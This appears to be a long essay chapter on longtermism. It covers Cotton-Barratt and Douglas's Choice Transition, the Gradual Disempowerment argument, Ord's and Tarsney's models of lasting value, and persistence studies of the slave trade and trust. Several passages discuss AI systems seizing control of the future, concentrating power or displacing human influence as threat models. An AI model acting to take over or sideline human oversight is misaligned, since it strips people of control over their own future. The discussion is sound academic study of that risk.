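Cotton-Barratt and Douglas are more confident that someone will eventually take charge. Their essay *The Choice Transition*, which described the three barriers to steering, begins with the forces that shaped the world before people tried to. Physics produced the conditions for life, biological evolution produced minds, and cultural evolution produced farming and cities. Unlike these forces, people can anticipate what might displace them, so if they became the dominant force, they might prevent it.

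This change, the Choice Transition, would happen if a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition had enough foresight to shape how new forces emerge, really cared about long-term consequences, and was able to coordinate. These three criteria correspond to the three barriers to steering.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say the world now falls far short on all three, but their best guess is that some agent or group will very likely meet them at some point. Many people with different values could do it together, perhaps in a well-informed democracy, as long as they could avoid outcomes that nobody wanted. Doing so would not require a dictator or complete control over nature.

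AI could help by giving people better forecasts and plans. It could also make agreements easier to reach. For example, each side could give its secrets to a temporary AI negotiator that is deleted afterward. AI inspectors could check that a country was obeying a treaty without revealing what else they saw. But AI systems might also steer the future themselves, with or without anyone's consent. And they could concentrate power, since a ruler with capable machines would depend less on workers and on deputies who might disobey.

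AI could also make competition harsher. A company today can spend money on things its owners and staff value because its rivals can't expand overnight and are also run by people with consciences. AI-run rivals might be able to expand that fast, and might have no conscience. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think this would probably delay a transition rather than prevent it, because the people or systems that the companies served could eventually agree to restrain them. If AI also automated research, this could all happen very quickly.

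Their confidence makes most sense if the transition is permanent. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each century that someone gains lasting control. After 500 centuries, the chance that someone has done so is over 99 per cent. But if those in control also have a 1 per cent chance each century of losing it, in the long run someone will be in control only about half the time. And if stronger competition halves the chance of gaining control every century, the chance that anyone ever gains it is only about 2 per cent.

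A reader's comment under the essay gives a reason to doubt that the steering group could stay in charge permanently. The group would have to control competition of every kind forever, including competition inside its own decision-making. People usually learn by trying several things and keeping what works, which is a kind of selection. A civilisation that still wanted to improve at anything would therefore have to keep some competition going, and some of its ideas or institutions might spread because they were good at gaining power.

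A Choice Transition could also come too late for people today. If competition had already changed what the most powerful minds wanted, they might very effectively choose a future that nobody alive today would have chosen.

### How people could lose influence gradually

Douglas is also a co-author of a paper about how AI might weaken people's control without any machine seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the argument in six steps:

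1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems useful partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
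5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. People could therefore become permanently unable to command resources or influence events, and might not survive.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumers' spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Most people can buy a cup of coffee because they can earn money by doing useful work. Like Mechanize's founders, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that refuse to use cheaper AI workers to fall behind. When past machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others, but AI may eventually be able to do those too.

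States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them reasons to educate their citizens and avoid provoking a revolt. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police would have less need to do either. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

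They make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to disappear with them, but one that AI systems could spread among themselves would not need healthy human followers. This is the most speculative part of the paper. Its main example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted its conversations online, developers trained later models on text that included them, and some of those models could easily imitate it. Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it fascinating.

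One system may not be able to correct another. If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their profits to influence the government, as tobacco companies did for decades.

People could lose power without becoming poor. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, they stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The evidence for the milder outcome is better. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, another co-author, gives the example of the English aristocracy. Nobody had to seize the aristocrats' estates, because a huge new source of wealth appeared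 and they mostly failed to share in it. English kings likewise went from great power to being figureheads. The kings and many of the aristocrats stayed rich, but they lost power to other people rather than to AI systems.

The evidence from oil states is also mixed. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits and little say in government. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government gets a new source of money, though Norway still needs human workers and taxpayers.

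Before the paper appeared, Hanson had argued in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) that many worries about AI go too far. He attributes them partly to a fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AI will be like. He thinks ordinary economics still applies, with AI systems treated as workers or machines. That may be so, but ordinary economics does not guarantee that wages will stay high when something else can do the same work for less, or that losing political influence will be harmless.

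*Why do we need social singularity?* points out, in reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, that accounts of this kind assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. But mass unemployment could cause a recession that cuts off investment in AI, or provoke a revolt while the government still relies on human soldiers. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore stronger if people lose influence slowly and comfortably, because they would then have less reason to resist.

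*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) tries to set out the sequence more exactly, from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't afford basic needs. It classes the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, and recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. A guaranteed income would prevent the last step, but it would not solve the problem of dependence on the state.

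Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of some of them, taxing AI profits, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more people will gain by evading it. They also admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

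Their argument complicates Assadi's list of conditions. Gradual disempowerment is largely a failure of coordination, but a world government might not fix it. If that government no longer needed its citizens, it could prevent an evolutionary future and still ignore what people wanted. An AI system that obeyed its owner would not solve the problem either, because the owner would still have to compete with everyone else's AI systems.

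### Hanson's case against central control

Hanson does not believe people controlled their history before AI. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, he argues that the world used to be too fragmented and competitive for any group's decisions to have global effects. He also doubts, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that expert deliberation has done much to change people's values. If he is right, AI would not take away control that humanity once had. But people might still lose an important form of influence, since foragers, farmers and factory workers all had some influence over societies that could not do without them.

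According to Hanson, elites around the world now share a culture and discuss policy with one another, so governments adopt similar policies without a world government. Hanson considers this dangerous, although it sounds like progress toward Assadi's second condition. Cultures have improved mainly because there were many of them, and the less successful ones died out or copied the others. A single world culture has no rivals whose success could reveal its mistakes, and he expects it to decay until others replace it. A world government that included many different cultures might avoid this, but he thinks it would struggle to keep people's loyalty.

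Hanson therefore opposes William MacAskill's proposal that humanity should limit competition and take centuries to work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. MacAskill wants to preserve many different values in the meantime. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) calls the proposal "spectacularly bad". He replies that any body strong enough to regulate the world's competition could also lock in the world's values, and might lock them in much sooner than competition would. He suspects that many supporters of regulation believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

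This is a serious objection to a world government, but a weaker one to narrow agreements like the one on CFCs, which left countries free to differ about almost everything else. Hanson's alternative would also do serious harm, because competition between cultures corrects mistakes partly by letting societies fail, and the people in them suffer. If Assadi is right about the farmers and the foragers, competition also does not reliably favour the society whose members live best.

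## Whether the effects of present choices last or fade

A society that could restrain competition would still not control the long-run future if the effects of its choices faded. To compare effects that last with effects that fade, we need some way to measure a whole future. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws a curve that shows how much value human civilisation produces at each moment. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. If humanity has τ years left and v̄ is the average value per year, the total is

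V = v̄ × τ.

On a graph of value over time, an action is worth the area it adds under the curve minus the area it removes. The method works with many theories of value, as long as value can be added up and assigned to dates. It doesn't discount later value, and it leaves out parts of morality unrelated to value, such as rules that nobody may break.

Nobody knows the shape of the curve, so Ord studies four simple changes whose value depends on only a few of its features. An advancement moves the whole curve earlier, for example by a year. A speed-up makes everything happen faster from now on, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain raises value by the same amount at every time, and an enhancement raises it by the same percentage.

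In the table, v₀ is the value per year now and v_τ is the value per year when humanity ends. The example assumes that humanity ends in a million years and that value rises steadily from 1 unit a year to 9 over that time. The average is then 5 units a year, and the total is 5 million units.

| Change | Effect on total value | In the example | Scales with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by δt years, end date fixed | (v_τ − v₀) × δt | 1 year adds 8 | Height |
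| Advancement by δt years, end comes sooner too | −v₀ × δt | 1 year loses 1 | Present value only |
| Speed-up by a factor γ, end date fixed | (v_τ − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | 1% adds about 40,000 | Both height and length |
| Speed-up by a factor γ, end comes sooner too | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | 1% loses about 50,000 | Both height and length |
| Gain of δv a year | δv × τ | 0.01 a year adds 10,000 | Length |
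| Enhancement by a factor γ | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | 1% adds 50,000 | Both height and length |

An effect can last for the whole future and still be worth little. A one-year advancement makes people reach every later stage a year early for as long as humanity exists. But if the future were ten times as long and reached the same heights, the advancement would still add only 8, while the enhancement would add 500,000.

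Reducing the risk of extinction works like an enhancement. If people raise the chance of surviving the near future from 80 to 81 per cent, they multiply the expected value of everything afterwards by 1.0125. Over a million-year future, bringing all progress forward by a year is worth roughly as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks that increase in the chance of survival is much more achievable, since bringing all progress forward by a year might take the work of everyone alive for a year.

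Many changes that look like speed-ups or gains are advancements, because somebody else would have made them later. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only brought it forward. Scientists usually only bring their discoveries forward too. The phonetic alphabet may have been a speed-up, since people invented it only once. Saving a species from extinction can be a gain, because nobody could save it later.

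### Bringing progress forward

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord shows that how humanity ends determines whether faster progress makes life better for everyone who comes later, as economists often argue it does. Suppose humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, for a total of 15, and people bring all progress forward by a year. If the end date is fixed, the five years are worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the total rises to 20. If the end also comes a year sooner, only four years remain, worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total falls to 14.

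Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

The date of humanity's end is fixed if the cause is an asteroid or the death of the Sun, but it depends on what people do if they destroy themselves with a weapon they have invented, use up their resources, or slowly decline under bureaucracy. Historians have good evidence that progress has improved people's lives, but they can't tell from it whether progress will also shorten humanity's future. Economists have mostly missed the problem because their models usually assume an endless future, in which there is always another year to bring forward.

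Ord allows that progress could still be good. An advancement might help if the danger comes from the passing of time, because people would spend fewer years exposed to it before reaching safety. Better technology could also protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, although these natural risks seem smaller than human-made ones. Bringing forward only some kinds of progress, such as defences against new weapons, could lengthen the future. But a government that speeds up all research equally can't know whether it is helping unless it has some idea of how humanity will end.

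### How fast effects fade

So far the changes have been permanent. Critics of longtermism object that the effects of most actions wash out, leaving the distant future much as it would have been anyway. Suppose that an effect is worth v a year while it lasts, and that every year there is a constant chance r that something cancels it. The chance that it survives for t years is about e^(−rt). Adding up its value over all future years gives

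v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt = v/r.

The effect is worth 100v in total if the chance of cancellation is 1 per cent a year, and 1,000,000v if the chance is one in a million a year.

If reformers abolish a cruel punishment, their effect can end in two ways. A later government might bring the punishment back, or a time might come when other reformers would have abolished it anyway. If the yearly chance of reinstatement is 0.1 per cent and the yearly chance that others would have abolished it is 2 per cent, r is about 2.1 per cent and the reform is worth only about 48v. A reform can therefore add little, even if it is never reversed, when others would soon have made it.

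Usually nobody knows r. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that it is 1 per cent a year and a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a million. The expected value is

0.99 × 100v + 0.01 × 1,000,000v ≈ 10,100v,

and about 99 per cent of this comes from the unlikely case. Someone who averaged the two rates first would get a rate of about 0.99 per cent and a value of only 101v. That is wrong because a long-lived effect is probably one with a low rate. If the effect were still there after a thousand years, we could be more than 99 per cent sure that its rate was one in a million.

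An effect can therefore have an enormous expected value and still be very likely to disappear within a few centuries. The expected value may be reason enough to try for the effect, but people whose action works one time in a hundred do not control the outcome.

### Tarsney's model

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses similar reasoning to compare two ways of spending $1 million. A charity could spend it on public health in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on research into preventing a catastrophe that would end civilisation. Tarsney counts only the benefits of this research that arrive more than a thousand years from now.

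He chooses most of his numbers to be unfavourable to the research. He supposes that if everyone worked only on this research for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by one in 50 trillion.

If people stay on Earth, Tarsney assumes that civilisation will keep producing about 6 billion years of healthy life each year. The research is then worth roughly

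2 × 10^−14 × 6 billion / r = 0.00012/r.

This is more than 10,000 only if r is below about one in 80 million a year. Here r covers anything that would make it irrelevant whether people had survived the first thousand years, such as their dying out later or a new civilisation arising where the old one had died. Tarsney considers the threshold extremely demanding.

The threshold is much easier to meet if people settle other stars. Tarsney assumes that settlement starts in a thousand years, spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and averages 300 million people per star. The research is then the better choice if r is below about 0.000135, or one in 7,400 a year. The table shows how many times as valuable as the health grant the research would be.

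| Yearly chance of cancellation | If people stay on Earth | If people settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

A rate ten times lower makes the research ten times as valuable if civilisation stays on Earth. If civilisation spreads through space, the same reduction can make the research 10,000 times as valuable, because a civilisation that lasts ten times as long also reaches far more stars.

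Under more generous assumptions, the case for the research would hold even on Earth. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in 10 billion, and civilisation produced a hundred times as much value as it does now, the threshold would be 0.006 a year.

Tarsney sets minimum probabilities instead of estimating r. He argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance of space settlement below one in a thousand. If settlement happens, he thinks there is at least a one in a thousand chance that r is no higher than one in a million a year. The chance of both is then at least one in a million, which makes the research about 47 times as valuable as the health grant. If he adds a one in a million chance that each star could support enormous numbers of digital minds, the research becomes about 160 billion times as valuable.

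A reviewer told Tarsney that the chance of these digital minds, or of very fast space travel, might be as low as 10^−1000. He thinks that is overconfident, but admits that the evidence can't settle this. So the case for the research may depend on what he calls "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs". Most of the research's advantage could come from a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10^−18 or less. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to ignore such small chances would choose the health grant, but philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable.

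Tarsney thinks people lack long-run influence mainly because they lack knowledge, not power. He imagines someone with only ordinary abilities who knows the odds of every result of every possible action. She could write a book of instructions for putting civilisation on a better course, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade leaders to follow it. If he is right, people can already take actions that would improve the distant future, and the difficulty is identifying them.

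### How many decisions matter in the long run

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) asks how often a person's best option is one whose expected long-run benefits exceed the short-run effects of anything else they could do. He argues that such actions are rare among the options people really have.

Most actions have very little chance of a huge effect. Suppose an action's long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance that it saves more than 50 lives is less than one in a million, and the chance that it saves billions is too small to matter. Some historical evidence supports this view, since even the effects of heavy bombing have often faded within a few decades.

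Possible good and bad effects also tend to cancel out. A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, but might equally crash into her main opponent. The Romans changed the course of Western history when they destroyed Carthage, and it is still hard to say whether the change was for the better. Thorstad concludes that when people have little evidence about an action's distant effects, they should expect the net value of those effects to be near zero. This conclusion is more convincing for the driver than for a donor who buys bed nets, because the donor faces complex cluelessness.

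People also can't choose options they haven't thought of. Perhaps treating seventeen particular children for blindness, on particular days, would greatly improve the whole future. A donor with $5,000 has no way of finding those children. She is choosing among a few charities, and the main expected benefit of each is that some children will be able to see.

Thorstad accepts that some decisions are different. His example is the Spaceguard Survey, a set of American projects that has mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. An asteroid this size hits the Earth about once every 600,000 years. He supposes that an undetected one would have a one in a million chance of causing extinction, and uses a low estimate of 10^13 future lives.

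Thorstad calculates a cost of about $7 per expected life from these figures, but the correct result is about $42,000. His calculation leaves out the 1 in 6,000 chance that such an asteroid hits this century. Good health programmes save a life for several thousand dollars, so the survey is the worse choice on the low estimate of future population. It is still far better value if the future contains many more people, and some estimates are as high as 10^55. In the revised version of *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad keeps the $7 figure but is more cautious about the example. He also argues that longtermists must show that a given decision escapes these problems.

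Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, accept that the effects of some decisions fade, but argue that the effects of how a whole society spends its money do not. They look for "persistent states", conditions the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. If the world could soon enter either a better or a worse persistent state, and people can change the odds, the effects of changing them will not fade quickly. Extinction is their clearest example, and rule by a superintelligent AI system is another.

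Spending $100 on bed nets saves an estimated 0.025 lives in the near future. The table gives the same source's estimates of how many future lives $100 would add if spent on reducing various risks. For AI, the figures are the equivalent number of lives saved.

| Use of the money | If 10^24 future lives are expected | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
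| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate of future lives, AI is the only remaining opportunity that does more good than bed nets, and the figures for it have the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They admit that they have no hard data for this. Astronomers know much more about asteroids, but further work on them would bring a far smaller benefit.

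Greaves and MacAskill add that a society doesn't need to know yet how to help the distant future. It could fund research into the question, or invest its money until a good opportunity appears. Critics would therefore have to be nearly certain that no such opportunity exists now or ever will. It is hard to be that certain, although an investment fund would also have to survive until then and keep its original purpose.

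Thorstad could accept much of this, because his claim is about how many decisions have foreseeable effects on the distant future, and Greaves and MacAskill need only a few good ones. If all three are right, most people's choices have no such effect, and whatever control humanity has over the distant future comes from a handful of unusual decisions.

### Whether extinction is a special case

In the essay on path dependence for Forethought, MacAskill argues that preventing human extinction is less exceptional in having lasting effects than people think. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation, with hundreds of millions of years to do so before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would one day settle our part of the universe.

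The chance that nobody takes our place is then about 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, which leaves a 75 per cent chance of a replacement. If the replacement would be as good as our own civilisation, preventing human extinction keeps 25 per cent of its apparent value. If it would be half as good, preventing extinction keeps 62.5 per cent. If it would be one and a half times as good, the value is 1 − 0.75 × 1.5, or −12.5 per cent, so preventing extinction would make the long-run future slightly worse.

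MacAskill's probabilities are guesses. Tarsney cites research in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent life arises in the universe differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. But the calculation shows that someone who wants as much value as possible has to compare a future with people both to an empty one and to one with whoever might come next. Someone whose only goal is for people to keep making the main decisions doesn't need to make such comparisons.

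Similarly, if AI systems took over, they would probably build a civilisation of their own. So anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to think people can judge that but not, say, whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

Preventing one catastrophe also doesn't protect people from the next. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at one in six per century, Ord's estimate for the next hundred years. Averting a catastrophe today would add only about 550 years, on average, to humanity's future. If later generations cut the risk to one in a million per year, averting the same catastrophe would add about a million years. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what those generations do.

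Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody is justified in thinking that a nuclear war or human extinction would be more likely to have bad consequences than good ones a billion years from now. If he is right, estimates like 10^24 future lives can't guide anyone's choices, since most of those lives would come very late. Less ambitious forms of longtermism would survive. In Tarsney's model with space settlement, for example, if the chance of a later event cancelling the research's effect is one in 100,000 a year, 99 per cent of the research's value arrives within about a million years.

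Schwitzgebel also argues that if our actions might have infinitely many good and bad effects, any finite benefit makes no difference to the total. But this argument would be just as good a reason to ignore the children whom bed nets save this year, so it is not a problem only for people who care about the distant future.

MacAskill thinks other changes could last as long as extinction. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. For changes to last that long, the cancellation rate would have to fall, perhaps because AI-run institutions could preserve their goals much better than human ones. An effect would then only have to survive until the rate fell. Suppose a reform faces a 1 per cent chance of cancellation each year for a century, and one in a million a year after that.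 It has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the century, so it is worth about 366,000v. If the rate stays at 1 per cent for a thousand years first, the reform's chance of surviving them is about one in 23,000, and it is worth only about 143v.

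## What history shows about lasting influence

Nobody can observe an effect for a million years, but we have evidence of effects that have lasted a few centuries. Some of it is about whether past events still matter today. The rest is about whether people who tried to shape the distant future got what they wanted, which is a harder test.

Economists call research on the lasting effects of past events persistence studies. *Persistence studies* (Cioni, Federico and Vasta, 2022) counted 75 of them in ten leading economics journals since 2001. A typical study tests whether a long-ago difference between places or peoples, such as whether their farmers used the plough, is related to differences between them today. The original difference can date back thousands of years, but *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* counts any effect that operates over a decade or more.

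### The slave trade and trust

In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) asked whether the slave trade still affects how much Africans trust one another. Early in the trade, armies and raiders captured most of the slaves. Later, people increasingly kidnapped others or tricked them into slavery, partly to exchange them for guns. In the 1840s a German missionary, Sigismund Koelle, recorded how 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone had been enslaved. Relatives or friends had sold almost 20 per cent of them. Distrust protected people under these conditions, and Nunn and Wantchekon suspected that parents kept teaching it to their children after the trade ended.

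Nunn and Wantchekon measured trust using the 2005 Afrobarometer, a survey of 17 African countries. Interviewers asked people how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours, local council, own ethnic group and other groups. The answers ran from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). Nunn and Wantchekon then combined shipping figures with records of the ethnic origins of about 100,000 slaves to estimate how many people each ethnic group had lost between 1400 and 1900, relative to the size of its land.

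They then compared about 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups, allowing for their country, age, education, occupation and religion. People from groups that had lost more people to the slave trade were less trusting. For each standard deviation increase in a group's losses, its members' trust today was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower, depending on whom they were asked about. This effect is small, and the slave trade accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in how much people trusted their neighbours.

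Groups that already distrusted one another may have sold more slaves, so the mistrust could have come first. To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast as a natural experiment. Traders bought slaves at the coast, so groups near it lost more people. Most of these regions had no overseas trade before the slave trade, so there was no other obvious reason for distance from the sea to affect trust. When Nunn and Wantchekon used only the differences in losses that distance could predict, the estimated effect on trust was slightly larger. In Europe and Asia, they found no clear relation between trust and distance from the coast.

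Among people who no longer lived where their ancestors had, what had happened to their ancestors mattered at least twice as much for mistrust as what had happened in the place where they now lived. This suggests that families passed on the mistrust, and that weak courts and governments were not the only cause.

Even if all of this is right, it does not show that the effect is permanent. The trade went on for more than 400 years and had ended only about a century before the survey. Nunn and Wantchekon accept that the mistrust may still be fading. They mention a study which found that East Germans, after about 45 years of communism, had come to favour government intervention more than West Germans did. The study predicted that this difference would disappear within 20 to 40 years of reunification.

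### How large the effects are

Jaime Sevilla reviewed seven persistence studies, including this one, to help William MacAskill decide how far to rely on them in a book about longtermism. In *Persistence*, a critical review, Sevilla reran much of the analysis and pooled the results. Where the studies used natural experiments, a difference of one standard deviation in the past event caused a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations in the modern outcome. So if a person's ancestors had one standard deviation more exposure to the event than average, we would expect her to be at about the 54th percentile for that outcome today instead of the 50th.

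Sevilla calls this estimate naive, and it may well be too high, because it uses the results from each study that best survived criticism. It also depends almost entirely on two studies. One is Nunn and Wantchekon's, and the other argues that Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages have more civic spirit today. Sevilla could not confirm most of the second study's results. The one that held up was that these cities were more likely to receive a gold medal for resisting the fascist regime between 1943 and 1945.

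Sevilla could not tell whether effects like these fade, because seven studies of different subjects are too few to show a pattern. For anyone interested in the distant future, whether the effects fade matters more than how large they are.

National incomes give a rough idea of how fast the influence of the past fades. According to Voth's *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2020), differences in countries' income per person in 1500 account for about 20 per cent of the differences in 1998. That is a correlation of about 0.45 after 500 years. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, it would be 0.2 after 1,000 years and about 0.0003 after 5,000. Some of the correlation probably comes from geography, such as good harbours, which made countries rich in both periods. That part may never fade, but people did not cause it.

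### Whether the results are real

Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, argues that many persistence studies have found patterns in noise. Rich towns tend to be near other rich towns, and poor towns near other poor ones. Unrelated things, such as medieval heresy trials, also cluster geographically, and their clusters often line up with those of income by chance. A standard statistical test treats 200 towns as 200 separate pieces of evidence, when they may form only a handful of clusters.

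*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly 2019) measured the problem using pairs of unrelated random maps. Researchers usually call a relationship significant if chance would produce one that strong less than 5 per cent of the time. About 20 per cent of the pairs looked significant when places resembled their neighbours up to a tenth of the way across the map, and nearly half did when the resemblance extended three tenths of the way. Kelly then replaced the real data in 27 published studies with similar noise and concluded that only about a quarter of their results were robust. In a later analysis of 25 studies, *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly found that simple checks for geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

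Hans-Joachim Voth, an economic historian who co-wrote one of the studies Kelly tested, replied that the test was unfair. Kelly had used the first and simplest analysis in each paper, which did not yet allow for other differences between places. In a study of nineteenth-century Prussia, for example, Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found that more people could read in Protestant counties. In their simplest analysis, random noise did better than Protestantism 56 per cent of the time. When Voth added their full set of controls, including one for each district, noise did better only 1 per cent of the time. Voth also argued that a standard correction, devised by the economist Timothy Conley, was enough to fix the problem.

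Conley then joined Kelly to retest 30 studies in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024), this time including each study's full controls. They added flexible controls for geographical patterns and divided each map into a few large regions, so that neighbouring places no longer counted as independent evidence. Only two of the 30 results were still significant at the 5 per cent level. The table gives the probability of finding a relationship as strong as the one in the data if none existed.

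| Claim | Original analysis | With simple geographical trends | With the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that lost more slaves trust their neighbours less | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | 0.58 |
| More people could read in Protestant parts of Prussia | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Fewer women work where farmers once used the plough | Under 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| More people can read near former Jesuit missions | 0.024 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
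| German towns with medieval pogroms voted more for the Nazis | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Places where the Spanish Inquisition was more active are poorer | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | 0.03 |

This answers Voth's main objection, but the new method has a drawback. The slave trade followed a geographical pattern, so controls that remove such patterns may also remove part of a real effect. For the study of trust, Conley and Kelly also added controls for three areas in and around western Nigeria, where much of the original evidence came from. Sevilla had likewise found that the causal result disappeared without respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, but they made up about a quarter of the sample, and leaving them out is hard to justify. Conley and Kelly write that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand."

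New surveys test the result on trust more directly. Deconinck and Verpoorten, in *Narrow and scientific replication*, confirmed it with the 2008 Afrobarometer. But Zanella (2025), in a replication with the same title as the original study, could not reproduce some of the central findings with later rounds. The mistrust may be fading, or the effect may never have been as general as it seemed. Berggreen and Gokmen (2024), in *Heterogeneous Effects of the Slave Trade on Mistrust in Africa*, found the effect only in societies that had practised slavery themselves. Cao and Rusch (2025), in *Modern Slavery and Mistrust*, give some separate support to the idea that enslavement breeds mistrust. They found less trust in the parts of Romania and India with more human trafficking. But their evidence is about living victims, so it can't show that mistrust lasts for centuries.

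The two sides now agree that researchers have to check for spurious geographical patterns. Voth and Becker have helped write software for this. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) describes the software.

Better statistics will not recover the studies that nobody published. If researchers tested 20 historical events against 50 modern outcomes, they would expect about 50 of 1,000 results to look significant by chance alone. Voth points out that no one seems to have published evidence that women have less equality today where people once burned witches, though the argument would be easy to make. Several researchers may have looked, found nothing and moved on. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, add that many studies compress history by jumping from a distant cause to the present, which misses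 the institutions that changed in between.

Some lasting effects are obvious without any of these methods. Millions of people in South America speak Portuguese because of where Portuguese ships landed 500 years ago. Many French cities stand where the Romans put them, although other sites would have been better for later trade. British towns mostly collapsed after the Romans left, and the towns that replaced them were more likely to have good access to rivers or the sea. The Romans therefore influenced the map of France for more than 1,500 years, without intending to affect medieval trade.

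An old event can also start to matter again because somebody finds a use for it. Ottoman armies burned and plundered Austrian towns when they marched on Vienna in 1529 and 1683. For most of the twentieth century, these towns were no more right-wing than others. Then, in 2005, the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union, and it gained more support in the towns that the Ottomans had attacked. Modern politicians had given the raids a new political meaning, although a simple comparison of old raids and recent votes would suggest centuries of continuous hostility.

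### People who aimed at the distant future

Persistence studies mostly concern events whose effects nobody planned. The table lists some better-known attempts to build something that would last.

| Attempt | Aim | Result | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Christianity | Convert people before the end of the world | More than 2 billion Christians | Nearly 2,000 years |
| Confucianism | Restore good government through virtue and ritual | Official doctrine of Chinese governments for most of two millennia | About 2,500 years |
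| Mohism | Equal concern for everyone and an end to wars of aggression | Died out as a movement | About 300 years |
| United States Constitution | A stable republic and a stronger union | Still in force, with 27 amendments | Over 237 years |
| Benjamin Franklin's trusts | Loans for young tradesmen, then money for public purposes | Paid out, but far less than Franklin had calculated | 200 years |
| Ford Foundation | "Public welfare" | Still rich, but a founder's grandson resigned in protest | 40 years |

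Christianity is probably the most successful of these, but its founders did not plan for the long run. Many early Christians expected the world to end within their lifetimes. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that there were about 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and about 6 million by 300, which requires growth of only 40 per cent per decade. Early Christians were trying to save the people around them, and the methods they used successfully also made the religion last. But they may well not have approved of the crusades or the wealth of later popes.

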